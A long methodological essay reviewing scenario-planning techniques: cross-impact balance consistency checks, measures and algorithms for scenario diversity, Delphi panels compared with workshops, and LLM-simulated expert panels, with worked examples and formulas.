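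Even calling the CIB test "necessary" is too strong, because it adds up influences one at a time, and some influences matter only in combination. In Ross and Ross's own study of German energy policy, public acceptance and fast permits together promote electricity grid construction more than their separate effects would suggest. An ordinary matrix has no entry for this, so they had to add a rule that gives the link an extra point when both conditions hold. Workshop participants can describe such a combined effect in a sentence, so they may have a good reason for a scenario that fails the CIB test.

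To avoid the circularity, researchers could rewrite the scenarios from both methods in the same format, remove the labels, and ask experts who had seen neither the matrix nor the workshop to rate their coherence. A cheaper option would be to have two panels fill in separate matrices, generate the CIB scenarios from one, and score both the CIB and workshop scenarios with the other. If CIB still had an advantage, it would not be because its scenarios had been selected to fit the scoring matrix. Judging by Schweizer and O'Neill's panels, an advantage that rests on widely shared views, such as those on governance, would probably survive, but one that rests on a view like panel A's on innovation might not. Human raters would be better than a second matrix, though, because a second matrix would still favour scenarios built by adding up pairwise judgements.

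Defenders of CIB can reply that the matrix contains experts' views on how the world works, so it isn't an arbitrary standard. Lloyd and Schweizer argue that people judge one relationship at a time more reliably than they judge a whole future. If a storyline conflicts with many such judgements, that is a reason to doubt it. This argument is convincing for relationships researchers understand well, such as the link between schooling and income, but much less so where the experts disagree.

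I think a stronger reply, in principle, is that the workshop's own participants could fill in the matrix. If their storyline then scores badly, it conflicts with their own judgments rather than with an outsider's theory of the world. They can revise the storyline, change an entry, or explain which combined effect the matrix leaves out. CIB can therefore be used to check a workshop's storylines without replacing the workshop.

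Analysts can also test how sensitive the results are to errors in the matrix. Ross and Ross add random disturbances to the entries and propose reporting how often a scenario remains consistent. This helps with small, unrelated mistakes but not with a misconception that all the experts share, because the disturbances are centred on what they said.

### Futures in transition

Lloyd and Schweizer justify the consistency rule by saying it picks out stable scenarios, which they want for long-term trends. But a society in the middle of a change may not be stable. A poor country that discovers oil, for example, could have high incomes and little schooling for a couple of decades, until the schools catch up. CIB would reject this combination, although a planner with a ten-year horizon might need to prepare for it.

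Lloyd and Schweizer quote a related complaint by Postma and Liebl, who found it striking how often situations occur that scenario writers had left out or excluded as impossible or inconsistent. Lloyd and Schweizer cite the complaint to support CIB's systematic search, but it also applies to CIB whenever users discard a scenario because of its score.

The simplest remedy is to relax the threshold, as Schweizer and O'Neill did when they kept scenarios with scores up to 9. This keeps scenarios that narrowly fail the consistency test, but it still excludes a future that is badly out of balance for a time. The more analysts relax the threshold, the fewer scenarios the test rules out.

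Other researchers have added time to the method, for example in *An approach to extend Cross-Impact Balance method in multiple timespans* (2023). In *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, scenarios develop over a series of periods, with random shocks to the matrix and to the sums. The paper describes the result as "structured expert judgement stepped through time on a thin cross-impact scaffold". Ross and Ross work in five-year steps from 2025 to 2050. They let some factors, such as public acceptance, change with fixed probabilities regardless of the rest of the scenario, and part of each shock carries over into the next period.

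These extensions produce paths as well as end points, which answers part of the objection. However, Ross and Ross concede in a footnote that their framework still revolves around equilibrium. It does not explicitly model a break after which the old relationships no longer hold, and they think modeling one would require fundamental changes to CIB. If such a break is one of a topic's main uncertainties, I would check why a scenario failed before using its CIB score to exclude it.

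### Recent work on energy scenarios and AI-simulated panels

Energy researchers still recommend CIB, though mostly without comparing it with a workshop. In *Using Cross-Impact Balance Analysis to Quantify the Internal Consistency of Energy Transition*, Song, Zhang and Lu (2025) argue that modellers should use CIB to screen their assumptions before running an energy model. A model can produce neat numbers from assumptions that don't fit together, such as a rapid switch to electric transport and heating without the grid to support it, or ambitious climate policy from a government too weak to carry it out. Despite its title, the paper doesn't score any scenarios. Song and colleagues say that a consistent scenario may still be unlikely, and that the choice of factors and the judgements are subjective. Their case for using CIB as a filter is sensible, but it doesn't establish whether the scenarios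 that pass are better than a workshop's.

Ross and Ross did produce scenarios, but without human experts. They had a single large language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, play a panel of five specialists in policy, technology, infrastructure, society and international affairs. The simulated specialists chose 15 factors for Germany's energy transition, defined three states for each, and agreed on all 1,890 entries in the matrix (15 × 14 × 9). Ross and Ross instructed them to argue and not to converge too quickly, but required one agreed answer on each item.

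They also gave each entry a confidence rating from 1 to 5. Ross and Ross translated the ratings into margins of error, with wider margins for later years, and ran the simulation 10,000 times, drawing a slightly different matrix each time. A simulated panel of ten stakeholders, instructed to prefer pathways that reach net-zero emissions by 2050, then chose one pathway. Three more simulated experts turned it into numbers for energy models.

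Ross and Ross estimate that the process takes days, compared with months for a conventional one, at almost no marginal cost. They also kept transcripts of more than 250,000 words, so anyone can look up the written reasons for an entry, though these may not be what determined the model's answer.

The simulated panel makes consistency even harder to assess. The same model chose the factors, filled in the matrix and later judged the pathways, so it is an even less independent judge than a team of human analysts would be. Five roles played by one model also aren't independent in the way that separately questioned experts are. Ross and Ross mention that different models could play the different experts, which might help a little. They report no comparison of the matrix with one filled in by people, and call the study a proof of concept.

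*Beyond Consistent Scenarios* (2026) lists the fully consistent scenarios from the same matrix, which range from a future locked into fossil fuels to one on course for net zero. In two pairs, the scenarios differ from each other in only one of the 15 factors. A set of fully consistent scenarios can therefore contain near duplicates, so consistency alone is a poor guide to which scenarios to present.

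AI-simulated experts have been checked against real ones on other tasks. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) used two human panels' estimates of how likely someone would be to develop malware successfully with help from AI models of varying capability. A panel simulated with GPT-5.1 differed from one of the human panels by 5.0 percentage points on average, less than the two human panels differed from each other. The human study came out after the model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised the answers. But on one item the simulated panels gave 51 to 61% and the human panels 30 to 39%. The human experts had pointed out that this item was a misleading guide to difficulty, which may explain the gap.

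*Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) is less encouraging, because the five models it tested rated cybersecurity risks 1.66 points lower on average than human experts did. Participants at a workshop summarised in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) considered human specialists the most valid source of risk estimates but noted that they are scarce. They thought simulated experts might supplement or replace human ones within a structured procedure such as a Delphi.

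None of these results transfers directly to cross-impacts. A probability estimate can be off by ten points without much harm, but a wrong sign in a matrix can turn a consistent scenario into an inconsistent one. But CIB is unaffected by some errors that would ruin a risk estimate. Halving every entry in the matrix or adding the same number to all the states of a factor leaves the list of consistent scenarios unchanged, because only the ranking of the sums matters. A model would therefore do no damage by systematically understating every influence, but it would by confusing strong influences with weak ones.

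A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give a simulated panel the factors and definitions that Schweizer and O'Neill gave their experts, have it make the same 1,404 judgements, and see whether it differs from panels A and B more than those two panels differ from each other. A model may have seen the matrix in training, since it has been public for years, so new human judgements on a new topic would give a cleaner comparison.

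## Which methods give a more diverse set of scenarios?

Methods that search directly for diverse scenarios avoid the near duplicates that can pass a consistency test, and they give the most diverse sets by their own measures. It is unclear how much more diverse these sets are than those from a workshop, because researchers have mostly measured published sets or demonstrated an algorithm, without asking a workshop group to work on the same problem.

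### Distance and coverage

The simplest distance between scenarios *a* and *b* is the number of factors on which they differ:

$$d(a,b)=\sum_{j=1}^{J}[a_j\neq b_j]$$

Here *J* is the number of factors, and the bracket equals 1 if the two states differ and 0 if they are the same. A set of *K* scenarios has *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs. Analysts can report the mean distance over all pairs or the smallest distance, which is the distance between the two most similar scenarios.

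The other measure is coverage. Seeve and Vilkkumaa (2022), in *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning*, call a set diverse if every state of every factor appears in at least one scenario. Written as a share, this is

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\sum_{j}\left|\{s_j : s\in S\}\right|}{\sum_{j}M_j}$$

where *S* is the set of scenarios and $M_j$ is the number of states of factor *j*. The numerator counts the different states that appear somewhere in the set, and Seeve and Vilkkumaa require the share to be 1.

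This test is easy to pass when factors have few states. If every factor is either low or high, two scenarios are enough, one with everything low and one with everything high. A stricter version counts how many of the possible pairs of states from different factors, such as high growth and low immigration, appear together in a scenario.

### An example with five factors

Suppose a regional government is planning for 2045 with five factors, each either low (0) or high (1). In order, they are openness to trade, strictness of environmental rules, economic growth, electricity price, and immigration. Scenario 10101 has open trade, lax rules, fast growth, cheap electricity, and high immigration.

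A workshop group picks the first two factors as its axes. Its members believe that growth and immigration follow trade, and that the electricity price follows environmental rules, so their four scenarios are 00000, 01010, 10101 and 11111. An analyst instead proposes 00000, 11100, 00111 and 11011.

| | Distances between the six pairs | Mean | Smallest | Pairs of states shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
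| Workshop's set | 2, 2, 3, 3, 5, 5 | 3.33 | 2 | 32 of 40 |
| Analyst's set | 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 | 3.33 | 3 | 36 of 40 |

The mean distance is the same because it depends only on how often each state appears, not on which states appear together. With four scenarios, it is highest when each factor is low in two and high in two, as in both sets. The set 00000, 00000, 11111, 11111 also meets this condition and has the same mean of 3.33, but it contains only two different futures, so the smallest distance is a better guide.

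Both sets show all ten states, but they differ in which pairs of states they show. In the workshop's set, trade, growth and immigration always move together, and so do environmental rules and the electricity price, so the government would have no scenario in which the economy grows with closed borders, or in which electricity stays cheap under strict rules. The analyst's set has both, but in it open trade always comes with strict rules, and expensive electricity with high immigration. Showing all 40 pairs takes at least six scenarios, so no set of four can do it.

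### Methods that select for diversity

Several researchers have automated the choice of scenarios. Analysts list the factors and the states each can take, remove the implausible combinations, and use an algorithm to pick a few dissimilar scenarios from the rest. Unlike a workshop group, they don't have to choose two axes first.

Lord, Helfgott and Vervoort (2015), in *Choosing diverse sets of plausible scenarios in multidimensional exploratory futures techniques*, look for the most diverse set of scenarios. They want the result to be robust to how participants framed the factors and states, and to what participants might consider diverse. Framing is a problem for any distance measure. In the example, three of the five factors are closely related to openness. If the group had merged these three into one factor, and environmental rules and electricity into another, the workshop's four scenarios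 would have covered every possible combination. So whether a set counts as diverse depends partly on how finely the participants divided the subject before anyone ran an algorithm. CGIAR, a partnership of agricultural research centres, has used Lord and colleagues' software for regional scenarios about food security, livelihoods and environmental change.

Seeve and Vilkkumaa object that methods like this one can leave out states that participants considered relevant and plausible. For example, if a factor can be low, medium or high and the distance measure counts the steps between them, an algorithm will favour the two extremes and may never pick medium. Their own method works in three steps:

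1. Experts rate every pair of states from −3 to +3 for how plausibly the two could coexist.
2. A computer averages these ratings for each possible combination and keeps the most consistent ones, usually 1,000 or 10,000.
3. An optimisation finds the smallest number of these combinations that together include every state. If several sets are equally small, it picks the one whose least consistent scenario is as consistent as possible.

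The set needs at least as many scenarios as there are states in the factor with the most states, so a factor with four states requires at least four scenarios. States that appear in none of the combinations kept in the second step do not have to be covered. A set can therefore pass the coverage test because the analysts have already removed the states that were hardest to fit in, although they can keep more combinations if they notice this.

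Seeve and Vilkkumaa describe a 2017 project in which Finland's National Emergency Supply Organization prepared scenarios for 2030. The project group drew on 20 expert interviews and existing reports, and chose the ten developments it thought most impactful and uncertain. Workshops usually select factors by the same rule, but keep two instead of ten. The group gave each development four states. Staff of Capful, the consultancy for which Seeve and Vilkkumaa's software was built, rated the 720 pairs of states and then revised some ratings with the client. The computer kept the best 10,000 of about a million combinations.

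The group did not use the optimisation, although it could have produced four scenarios that covered everything. The client wanted five scenarios, and wanted some of them to include combinations of states that might not be among the most consistent. The group therefore chose by hand, using a map on which similar combinations appear close together. The map is based on a distance that gives rare states more weight:

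$$d(a,b)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{J}\sum_{m}\frac{1}{p_m}\left(z_{am}-z_{bm}\right)^2}$$

Here $z_{am}$ is 1 if scenario *a* contains state *m* and 0 otherwise, and $p_m$ is the share of the retained combinations that contain that state. A state found in 5% of those combinations counts ten times as much as one found in 50%. The map is only a rough guide because its two dimensions captured about 31% of the variation. It didn't show most of the difference between the third and fifth scenarios.

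Participants said informally that they liked being able to keep all the relevant factors instead of choosing two at the start. But nobody wrote a two-by-two set of scenarios for the same problem, so the project doesn't show how much diversity the method added.

In *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces*, Carlsen, Eriksson and Dreborg (2016) applied a diversity method to an existing set, the storylines behind the IPCC's emissions scenarios, and found that it was not maximally diverse. This fits with the gap that Schweizer and Kriegler found in the same set. But hardly any set written by hand would be maximally diverse, and the IPCC's writers weren't trying to make theirs so. It would be more useful to know how far the set fell short, and whether a better one would have changed anybody's plans. Carlsen, Eriksson and Dreborg say that planners can combine their method with intuitive logics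 and keep the distinct logic that makes a good workshop scenario memorable.

A later study, *Diversity in global environmental scenario sets* (Carlsen, Talebian and colleagues, 2024), however, measured six major global sets and concluded that they did relatively well. It also describes a trade-off between covering more possible futures and avoiding redundant scenarios. The trade-off appears in the five-factor example, where 24 of the 32 possible futures differ from one of the analyst's four scenarios in at most one factor. A fifth scenario would come closer to some of the other eight, but it would differ from at least one of the first four in no more than two factors, because at most four scenarios can all differ from one another in three or more.

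Diversity can also be one criterion among several. In *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches*, Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues (2016) select, from the many futures a simulation model can generate, a small set that is both diverse and informative about where a proposed policy would fail. Selecting only for diversity could produce a set of futures in which the policy works well, and selecting only for failures could produce several scenarios that show the same failure.

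Eker and Kwakkel (2018) tested a similar combination in a computer search for good strategies. Searching with several scenarios, selected for policy relevance and diversity, produced more robust strategies and a wider variety of trade-offs than searching with a single reference scenario. This is some of the only evidence that scenario selection improves the strategies themselves. However, the comparison changed the number of scenarios as well as their diversity, so several scenarios chosen at random might have done nearly as well.

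### The trade-off with consistency

Factors influence one another, so scenarios that account for this tend to be similar. If trade drives growth, a scenario with closed borders and fast growth adds diversity but is harder to believe.

The five-factor example can show how much consistency a more diverse set costs. Seeve and Vilkkumaa define the consistency of a scenario *s* as the average rating of all its pairs of states:

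$$\bar c(s)=\frac{2}{J(J-1)}\sum_{i<j}c_{ij}(s_i,s_j)$$

These ratings concern coexistence, so the scores can't be compared with CIB's. Suppose the workshop group rates only the three links it believes in: trade with growth, trade with immigration, and environmental rules with the electricity price. A linked pair gets +1 if both factors are low or both are high, and −1 if they differ. The other seven pairs get 0, so the highest possible average is 3/10 = 0.3.

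| Set | Smallest distance | Consistency of the four scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop's: 00000, 01010, 10101, 11111 | 2 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 |
| Analyst's: 00000, 11100, 00111, 11011 | 3 | 0.3, −0.1, −0.3, 0.1 |
| Compromise: 00000, 01011, 10101, 11110 | 3 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 |

The analyst's set is more diverse, but its third scenario breaks all three links and gets the worst possible score. The compromise has the same smallest distance and also shows 36 of the 40 pairs of states, but its scores never fall below 0.1. It differs from the workshop's set only in immigration, which is now high in the closed economy with strict rules and low in the open economy with strict rules. The group would need a convincing explanation for that, but it could keep its two axes. The workshop's set was less diverse because every other factor followed one axis or the other, and different axes would not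 have helped if the group had filled in the scenarios in the same way.

In Seeve and Vilkkumaa's example of an electricity retailer, which has six factors and 1,728 combinations, including every state lowered consistency only modestly. The most consistent combination scored 1.73, and four scenarios could include every state with none scoring below 1.33. In a smaller version with three factors, they compare two sets that both include every state. All four scenarios in the first set score 2.33. The second set has a higher average (2.42) because it includes the two most consistent combinations, but two of its scenarios score only 2. Seeve and Vilkkumaa's rule picks the first set, which is sensible if users will dismiss a whole exercise because of one unconvincing scenario, but somebody who wants a few very coherent stories might prefer the second.

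How much diversity is lost also depends on how strictly analysts treat contradictions. If they score a combination by averaging over its pairs of states, several well-matched pairs can make up for one bad one. They can instead reject any combination that contains a flat contradiction, which keeps absurd scenarios out of the set. But if an expert has wrongly called two states incompatible, this rule removes every future that contains both.

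A systematic search for consistent futures can still increase diversity, as Lloyd and Schweizer expect, when a workshop's scenarios were neither very consistent nor very diverse to begin with. The trade-off is unavoidable only when a set can't improve on one criterion without getting worse on the other. The IPCC set had room to improve on both. The Finnish client may have been closer to a real trade-off, since it wanted states that fitted poorly with the most consistent combinations. This was a reasonable preference for an agency that plans for emergencies.

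### Structure and creativity in workshops

An organiser can also try to improve scenarios by giving a workshop more structure, for instance with fixed lists or diagrams that participants must fill in. In *Structure In Creativity*, van Vliet, Kok and colleagues (2012) examined whether this makes the results less creative, using participants' perceptions and indicators of creativity in the storylines from nine case studies across Europe. They found that structuring tools can reduce a workshop's creativity, although the effect seemed to vary by tool.

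Nine cases are a small sample for comparing several tools, and van Vliet and colleagues call for a larger data set. Workshops in different places also have different participants and topics, which may affect creativity as much as the tools do. Still, the finding agrees with Kosow's report that CIB left little room for creativity in her German project. A simple explanation is that people who spend the day filling in a table have less time to think of ideas outside it.

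Creativity and diversity are different, though. A group can write four very different scenarios from familiar ideas, such as boom or bust with strict or lax regulation, while another might have one startling idea and use it in all four. Van Vliet and colleagues' result suggests that structure may make the factors participants nominate less creative, but it doesn't show that structured workshops produce less diverse sets of scenarios. An organiser could let participants brainstorm freely and introduce the structure only when they select and combine factors.

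The choice of method may also affect what kind of stories people tell. FoAM's *Scenario methods*, a wiki page, quotes an exploratory comparison of the two-by-two matrix with three other ways of building scenarios. The methods led to different narratives and insights, and the participants experienced them differently. According to the comparison, hardly anyone has evaluated such effects. The result concerns differences between methods rather than the diversity within each method's set of scenarios, so it doesn't favour any of them. But it suggests that planners could widen their range by using two methods and pooling the scenarios.

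### Differences that don't matter to the user

Diversity along a dimension is useful only if it changes something the user cares about. A housing planner in the five-factor example might care only about growth and immigration. The workshop's four scenarios give her only two different futures, because the two factors are either both low or both high. The analyst's set gives her four. A manufacturer who cares only about trade and environmental rules would find four different futures in the workshop's set and two in the analyst's. The compromise set works for both of them, but a user who cares about trade and growth would find only two different futures in it.

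Analysts can allow for this by weighting the factors in the distance formula and giving a weight of zero to those that don't matter. They then have to know who will use the scenarios and for what, which is difficult for a set as widely used as the IPCC's.

Weighting the inputs may not be enough, because very different inputs can lead to the same outcome. In *The diversity of socio-economic pathways and CO2 emissions scenarios*, Guivarch, Rozenberg and Schweizer (2016) start from the idea that many kinds of society could cause the same amount of warming, and search a database of scenarios for diverse groups that share an outcome. An engineer designing a sea wall who needs to know only the amount of warming could treat all the scenarios in such a group as one. A health ministry would need to tell them apart, because the same heatwave does more harm in a poor society than in a rich one. A set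 should therefore be diverse in the outcomes that would change the user's decision, and in any conditions that would change what those outcomes mean for the user.

This also limits what we can conclude from a high diversity score. An analyst can always raise the distance between scenarios by adding factors that vary freely and don't affect the decision.

### Diverse scenarios and diverse participants

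Organisers often invite a wider range of people to try to get a wider range of futures. *Advancing a toolkit of diverse futures approaches for global environmental assessments* (Pereira and colleagues, 2021) lists including diverse actors, perspectives and contexts as one challenge and anticipating unpredictable conditions as another. It is right to separate them, because success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other.

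A varied group will probably nominate more factors and more extreme states. For example, members of a fishing cooperative may know about a risk that no economist has thought of. But if the group clusters its ideas and chooses axes by vote or by deferring to senior members, the minority's concerns may be left out of the scenarios. Five economists with a good algorithm can produce a set with a very high distance score, but the algorithm can only rearrange the factors they listed.

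There are also reasons to include diverse participants that don't depend on how far apart the scenarios are. People who will have to live with a policy may have a right to be heard about it, and they may trust the scenarios more if they helped write them.

Organisers can check whether the variety of a group's ideas carries through to its scenarios. In the intuitive-logics procedure, participants write down their first driving forces alone, which leaves a record of what each person considered important. An organiser could count how many of these forces differ between the finished scenarios and note who proposed them. If most came from the same two or three people, the group lost its diversity when it clustered the forces or chose the axes, and inviting more people next time would not help much.

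## What does a Delphi panel change compared with a workshop?

Delphi panelists answer separately and anonymously, so nobody has to contradict a senior colleague, and many more people can take part than in a workshop discussion. The organiser gets ratings from every participant, whereas a workshop may leave only the group's final decision. But somebody has to write most of the questions in advance, and the feedback between rounds tends to bring the panelists' answers closer together, which is awkward for scenario writers because they need to know which questions are still unresolved.

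### From projections to scenarios

*Lessons Learned from a Two-Round Delphi-based Scenario Study* (Schmalz, Spinler and Ringbeck, 2021) describes a project on door-to-door air travel in Europe in 2035, including the trips to and from the airport. The team first wrote projections, short statements about 2035 for the panel to rate. A projection works like a factor with two states, because it either comes true or doesn't.

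The team drafted 51 projections from a literature review and 18 interviews, mostly with people from the transport industry. It cut the list to 17 before the panel saw it, using a workshop with two mobility researchers and written tests with two more. The team wanted a short list because panelists drop out of long surveys.

The team contacted 113 people, of whom 43 completed the first round and 38 the second. Panelists rated each projection from 1 to 7 for probability, impact and desirability, and could explain their ratings. The first round produced 504 comments, which the team sorted into arguments for and against. In the second round, panelists saw the spread of the group's ratings, their own position within it and a summary of the reasons, and could revise their answers.

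To measure agreement, the team used the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the ratings:

$$\text{IQR}=Q_3-Q_1$$

Here a quarter of the ratings lie below $Q_1$ and a quarter above $Q_3$. The scenarios used only the seven of 17 projections that had an IQR of 1 or less. The team averaged each projection's ratings for probability, impact and desirability, treated the three averages as coordinates, and used an algorithm to group projections that lay close together. This produced three clusters, and the team wrote a scenario for each, drawing mainly on the panelists' comments.

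| Scenario | Projections | Mean probability | Mean impact | Mean desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised travel | 4 | 6.04 | 5.81 | 5.46 |
| Integrated travel | 2 | 6.29 | 6.08 | 5.97 |
| Game changer | 1 | 4.53 | 5.11 | 4.18 |

The procedure is easy to repeat, and three of the four algorithms that the team compared produced the same clusters. But it groups projections only by how similar their ratings are. Two developments can be equally likely, important and welcome and still be unrelated or even incompatible. Workshop participants at least discuss what causes what, although Cairns and Wright (2018) complain in *Advanced Methods in Scenario Development* that participants often draw their causal arrows loosely.

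The first two scenarios also have very similar ratings. Their averages are 0.63 apart, while the game changer's is at least 2.1 from either. Schmalz and colleagues say that personalised and integrated travel are not mutually exclusive, and the panel considered both very likely. A planner therefore gets two descriptions of one expected future, plus one development that could disrupt it. This may be useful, but it's very different from four futures that diverge along two axes.

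The selection rule explains part of this. A workshop group looks for factors with high impact and low predictability, whereas this team left the ten projections without consensus out of its scenarios. It discussed the most divisive ones separately and considered them valuable findings. But consensus doesn't always mean predictability. The game changer's average probability was close to the midpoint of the scale, so the panel mostly agreed that it was uncertain.

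None of the scenarios included a pandemic. By September 2020, demand for European airlines had fallen by more than 80% from a year earlier, and Schmalz and colleagues conclude that Delphi can't capture some uncertainties. The pandemic was left out at the nomination stage, and a workshop in 2018 might well have left it out too.

*Review of Delphi-based scenario studies* (Nowack, Endrikat and Guenther, 2011) recommends using Delphi in only one phase of a scenario project, so that the organisers can design the survey for that phase. This is sensible, since a panel may need open questions to suggest factors but needs a fixed list to rate them. The air-travel study suggests that Delphi is poorly suited to combining states, at least if the organisers do it by clustering average ratings.

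Nowack and colleagues also claim that Delphi makes scenarios more creative, credible and objective. Their evidence is a systematic review of how researchers have designed Delphi-based scenario studies. Such a review can identify existing designs and suggest good practice, but showing that Delphi increases creativity would require a comparison with scenarios made without it.

### Accuracy against face-to-face groups

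Researchers have compared Delphi with face-to-face groups many times, but mostly on the accuracy of their answers. The best-known review is Rowe and Wright's *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999). They went through the individual studies again in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (2001), and the table combines the two accounts. In a nominal group, members write down their answers alone, discuss them, then answer again alone.

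| Delphi compared with | Studies favouring Delphi | Studies favouring the alternative | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average of people who never interact | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| An ordinary discussion group | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| A nominal group | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Among the studies of discussion groups, Brockhoff's is the most worrying for scenario work. It found Delphi more accurate on almanac questions, such as the diameter of Jupiter, but seemingly less accurate on forecasts. Rowe and Wright suggest that the forecasts may have been harder. Projections for 2035 are mostly about whether something will happen, and in a study by Parenté and colleagues, Delphi panels did not become more accurate on that kind of question over the rounds, although they did become more accurate about when an event would happen.

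Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, reduce Delphi's score against discussion groups from 5–1 to 3–1, because two of the papers did not measure accuracy on numerical questions. They also ran an experiment in which they randomly assigned 227 students to 44 groups, 11 for each of the four methods, and asked them to estimate ten percentages that had correct answers. Overall, accuracy did not differ significantly between the methods. Delphi was more accurate than face-to-face meetings on two questions and about equally accurate on the other eight.

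This is weaker support for Delphi than Graefe and Armstrong probably expected. With Kesten Green, they had argued in *Methods to Elicit Forecasts from Groups* (2007) that Delphi was better than traditional meetings for forecasting. None of the eight specialists they consulted before the experiment expected meetings to outperform any of the structured methods. However, eleven groups per method are too few to rule out a moderate advantage, and the participants were students meeting for an hour, with no bosses present to defer to. They also rated personal communication more favourably than communicating by computer, which matters if participants must later act on the results.

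For scenario planners, comparing Delphi with nominal groups is more relevant than comparing it with ordinary discussion, because participants in an intuitive-logics workshop already write down their driving forces alone before discussing them, as members of a nominal group do. The workshop usually lacks a nominal group's final private judgement, but an organiser could add one by having participants rate impact and uncertainty on paper after the discussion. The evidence gives little reason to think that a full Delphi would be more accurate than a workshop with this addition.

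We would learn little about scenarios from even a clear win on accuracy, because researchers can't look up the right choice of axes as they can the answer to an almanac question. The experiments also omit the part of Delphi that would help most with nominating factors. In classical Delphi, panelists say in the first round which issues matter, and the organisers turn their answers into a questionnaire. According to Rowe and Wright, empirical studies invariably skip this step and start with fixed questions. The tallies therefore don't show whether a panel would come up with more or better factors than a workshop.

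### Convergence

Panelists' answers usually move closer together from round to round. This is an improvement if they move because they have learned something. Suppose half the panel expects airports to ban short flights, but lowers its ratings when a member points out that a court has already ruled such bans illegal. The disagreement was never a good basis for an axis. But panelists may also move towards the average merely because it is the average. The uncertainty is then as large as before, but the ratings no longer show it.

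A 1996 experiment by Rowe and Wright suggests that the kind of feedback people receive affects how they revise their forecasts. Some participants received the group's averages, some received other people's reasons, and some answered again without feedback. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts less than the others, but their changes tended to improve accuracy. The larger changes in the other two conditions did not. For scenario work, this supports sending panelists each other's reasons, and keeping the first-round ratings so that the organiser can see which disagreements disappeared without an argument to explain the change.

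The usual measure of consensus, the IQR, can also hide disagreement, because it ignores the lowest and highest quarters of the ratings. In a panel of 38, nine people could rate a projection's probability as 1 while the other 29 rated it as 6, and the IQR would be zero. The organiser would record perfect agreement even though almost a quarter of the panel disagreed sharply with the majority.

A Delphi panel does not have to reach consensus. Rowe and Wright say it is a mistake to add rounds to try to force agreement when panelists have fundamental reasons for their different forecasts. The Austrian university TU Graz describes the method as ending either in consensus or in separate clusters of estimates that analysts can treat as alternative futures.

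### Designs that keep the disagreement

Warth, von der Gracht and Darkow (2013), in *A dissent-based approach for multi-stakeholder scenario development*, deliberately asked about controversial projections. Their subject was electric vehicles in 2030, and 140 experts from 15 stakeholder groups took part in the survey, which was based in Germany. They found a high degree of dissent and examined it in five steps:

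1. They compared the stakeholder groups.
2. They tested for desirability bias, the tendency to think that welcome developments are more likely.
3. They checked how far a few extreme answers affected the results.
4. They looked for bipolarity, in which the panel splits into two opposing camps.
5. They used latent class analysis, a statistical technique that sorts people by the pattern of their answers, to find groups of like-minded experts.

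They then wrote seven scenarios that partly conflict with one another. The fifth step departs most from the air-travel study, because it groups experts instead of projections. Experts who think alike may work for very different organisations, and a comparison by employer would miss what they have in common. The stakeholder comparison was also statistically weak, because its groups averaged only about nine people.

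*Preparing, conducting, and analyzing Delphi surveys* (Beiderbeck, Frevel and colleagues, 2021) recommends at least 15 to 20 people per group. In their study of how Covid-19 would affect European football, 110 experts rated 15 statements. After eight weeks, the panel still disagreed on some of them. Removing extreme answers had no significant effect on consensus, and there was little sign of opposing camps. Some stakeholder groups did differ, but comparing four groups in six pairs on 15 statements takes 90 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, four or five would on average be significant by chance even if the groups held identical views.

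The football study shows that a dissent analysis doesn't always find a clear division to build scenarios on. Beiderbeck and colleagues still consider it worth doing, and they are right, because most of the steps take little work once the ratings exist. The check for desirability bias is especially useful. In the air-travel study, the panel rated its favourite scenario the most likely and its least favourite the least likely. With only three scenarios, this could easily be a coincidence, or the industry may be moving in the direction its experts want. An organiser couldn't notice this pattern in a workshop where participants assess only impact and uncertainty.

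Disagreement and uncertainty are different, however, and a planner needs to know about both. If panelists give probabilities instead of ratings from 1 to 7, simple arithmetic can separate them. Let $p_i$ be panelist *i*'s probability that a projection comes true, and $\bar p$ the average over *n* panelists. Then

$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2$$

The left side is the panel's overall uncertainty, which is greatest when the average is 50%. The first term on the right is individual panelists' uncertainty, and the second is their disagreement. If everybody says 50%, the total is 0.25, all of it individual uncertainty. If half say 10% and half say 90%, the total is again 0.25, but 0.16 of it is disagreement.

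A workshop chart might put both projections in the same place. A consensus rule would keep the one everybody is unsure about and discard the one that divides the panel, and a search for dissent would do the opposite. Either could make a good axis if its impact is high, so it makes more sense to select on overall uncertainty and impact, then use the level of disagreement to decide what to do next. If the panel is divided, the organiser can ask the two camps for their reasons and write a scenario around each, which isn't possible when everybody is unsure. The numbers also don't show the reasons for a disagreement. Crux analysts try to find these by scoring questions on how much of the disagreement they explain.

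### The missing comparison

None of the studies discussed here gave the same problem to both a Delphi panel and a workshop and compared the resulting scenarios. *Delphi Critique*, an early assessment of the method, called a systematic comparison of Delphi with scenarios, brainstorming and other planning techniques long overdue. A direct test may exist, because the literature is large. Beiderbeck and colleagues got 28,200 hits when they searched Google Scholar for "Delphi method" in a five-year period of publications.

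A first test could be small. Researchers could give the 51 draft projections from the air-travel study to several panels and several workshops, all recruited from the same pool of experts, and ask each group for the two most important uncertainties. If the panels chose similar pairs and the workshops didn't, the panels' choice would depend less on who took part. To find out whether the panels' axes were also better, the researchers would need to have people plan with scenarios built on each method's axes.

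## Do dimensions found by a simulation model serve decisions better?

Scenario discovery is a search for the conditions under which a particular policy fails, so its dimensions should be more relevant to a decision about that policy than dimensions a workshop group picked for their general importance. In *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015) interviewed experts, who considered these scenarios more useful for choosing between options but found qualitative scenarios easier to understand. None of the studies discussed here measured whether people make better decisions with model-found dimensions than with workshop-chosen ones.

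### How scenario discovery works

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, developed scenario discovery in the early 2000s. The IPCC's team had written its storylines first and had modellers quantify them afterwards. Scenario discovery reverses this order. Suppose a water agency has a plan for meeting demand until 2060:

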